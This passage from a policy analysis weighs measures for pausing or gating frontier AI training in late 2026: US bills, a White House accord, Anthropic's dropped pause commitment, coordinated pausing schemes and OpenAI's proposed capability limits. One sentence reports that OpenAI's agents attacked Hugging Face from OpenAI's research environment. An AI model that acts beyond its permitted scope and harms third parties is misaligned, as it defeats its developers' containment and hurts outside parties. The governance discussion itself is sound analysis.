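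In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report each quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they planned to conduct within six months. The government would have had about three to six months' notice, because a run that entered the six-month window just after one report would not appear until the next. That is enough time to build containment but not protection against misuse. The bureau never adopted the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

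### The proposals in Congress and the White House accord

Three US bills would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None was law in early December 2026. None would override stronger state laws, a change from July, when the first version of the FRONTIER Act aimed to replace state rules with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

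| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Decision it reaches | Effect there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | In force | Start of pre-training | Notice only |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Continuing development, use and release | Developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable |
| SB 53 | In force | Staff use and release | Developer must follow its own published framework |
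| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Mainly release | Independent evaluation; government can block a model, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release | Government approval required |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Training, staff use and release | Government tests before staff use and release; possible limits on growth |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None directly | Outside auditors |

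The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that clearly covers decisions made before a model is finished. It would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or the resources it puts into development. A limit on resources could affect the size of a training run or even chip purchases. To set one sensibly, officials would need a forecast of what those resources would produce.

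The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028. A developer that signed a contract for chips the day the bill passed would start pre-training in April 2028, RL in June and staff use in September, so staff use would be the first of these steps to start under the new rules.

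The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability can change a developer's decision without a gate. In the earlier example, raising the developer's expected share of the $10 billion loss from $1 billion to $5 billion would lower its threshold for the $60 million hold from 6% to 1.2%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports keeping liability but thinks it isn't enough on its own.

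Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, frontier developers have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors do not decide whether any run starts, but they could make a company's own rule more believable by checking whether the company followed it.

Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a gate before training as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. ABC News quotes him as calling for government to block "the training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

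The speed limit would restrict staff use of new models for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for such research, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Even if each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while six of 90 days would add almost a year and a half.

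### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. One of its reasons was the worry that the least careful companies would set the pace.

Inconclusive tests also made it hard to convince anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness. Some of the protections for higher levels, such as security against the most capable states, were probably more than any single company could provide.

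The change shows that a promise is weak if the company that made it can withdraw it. Anthropic gave up an obligation that others could hold it to, but it didn't rule out stopping, and it delayed a pre-training run nine months later. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

### Whether stopping alone only shifts the lead

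The argument against one company stopping on its own is that someone else will build the model anyway, perhaps less carefully. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post gave an example in which the chance that things go well is 80% if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if another company does. In that example, Anthropic would lower the chance by 20 percentage points if it stopped permanently.

A temporary hold is different, because the company may keep its lead. Suppose the hold raises the chance of a good outcome to 82% if the company stays ahead, and s is the chance that the hold costs it the lead. The hold is worthwhile when

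82(1 − s) + 60s > 80,

which means when s is below about 9%. If the rival is nearly as careful, with a 75% chance of a good outcome, the hold is worthwhile as long as s is below about 29%.

The answer therefore depends heavily on how much worse the rival would be, which nobody has measured. Each company is also judging its own carefulness, so if every developer believes it is the safest, all of them can use this argument to keep going.

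The argument from competition is strongest for misuse, because criminals can turn to a rival's model. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the harm came from OpenAI's own research environment, and stopping those agents would have prevented it whatever Anthropic or Google was doing. So a developer whose containment isn't ready can't justify starting reinforcement learning by pointing to a competitor.

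A company that stops may also influence the others. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and finds that those companies then often become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz thinks this works, but objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence and that its best practices are still far from good enough.

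### Agreeing to stop together

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a way around the problem. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. During the pause, the developers stop training and releasing such models, restrict access to those already released, and publish no related research. They investigate the danger, build safeguards, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

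The scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, hire the same auditor and all pause if any model fails the auditor's tests, or be required by law to pause. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that a developer should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the survey asked only about the principle. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a capability must be, and how similar another company's model must be for that company to pause too.

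Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree to hold back products may be breaking it. A shared auditor could reduce the problem by notifying each company separately. Alaga and Schuett also suggest that developers plan other work for their chips and avoid promising release dates, which would make a pause less disruptive.

Their trigger is a test of an existing model, so it comes too late for a decision made before training. A shared forecasting panel could provide an earlier one. It could ask every developer planning a large run the same question and tell each one only whether its own run had triggered the conditions, so rivals would not have to share their plans with each other.

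Support for coordination has grown since 2023. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools, which they said the world lacked, for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the companies wanted a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules.

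*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

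Altman and Brockman, like Pachocki, suggest perplexity as a shared measure and tie the first threshold to monitoring. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Developers would have to prove something before proceeding, so Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, is too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But no run would have to stop until someone specifies the limit and who judges compliance.

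A conditional promise could make it easier for companies to take the first step. A developer could adopt the sample rule now, to take effect once two named rivals have adopted it and a shared auditor has access to all three. If one company left, the others would be free to leave after 90 days. No company would have to stop alone, and a refusal to sign would be public. This works if each company would rather pause than race when the others pause too. If one of them would still rather race while the others pause, a government has to enforce the rule.

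Such an agreement would not cover developers in other countries. Fudan University, in a commentary on Anthropic's policy, concludes that a meaningful slowdown would need both the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may still be good. If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, a joint six-week hold would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, assuming the Chinese companies kept going. That lead is long enough for one or two such holds without an international agreement, but not for one before every new model.
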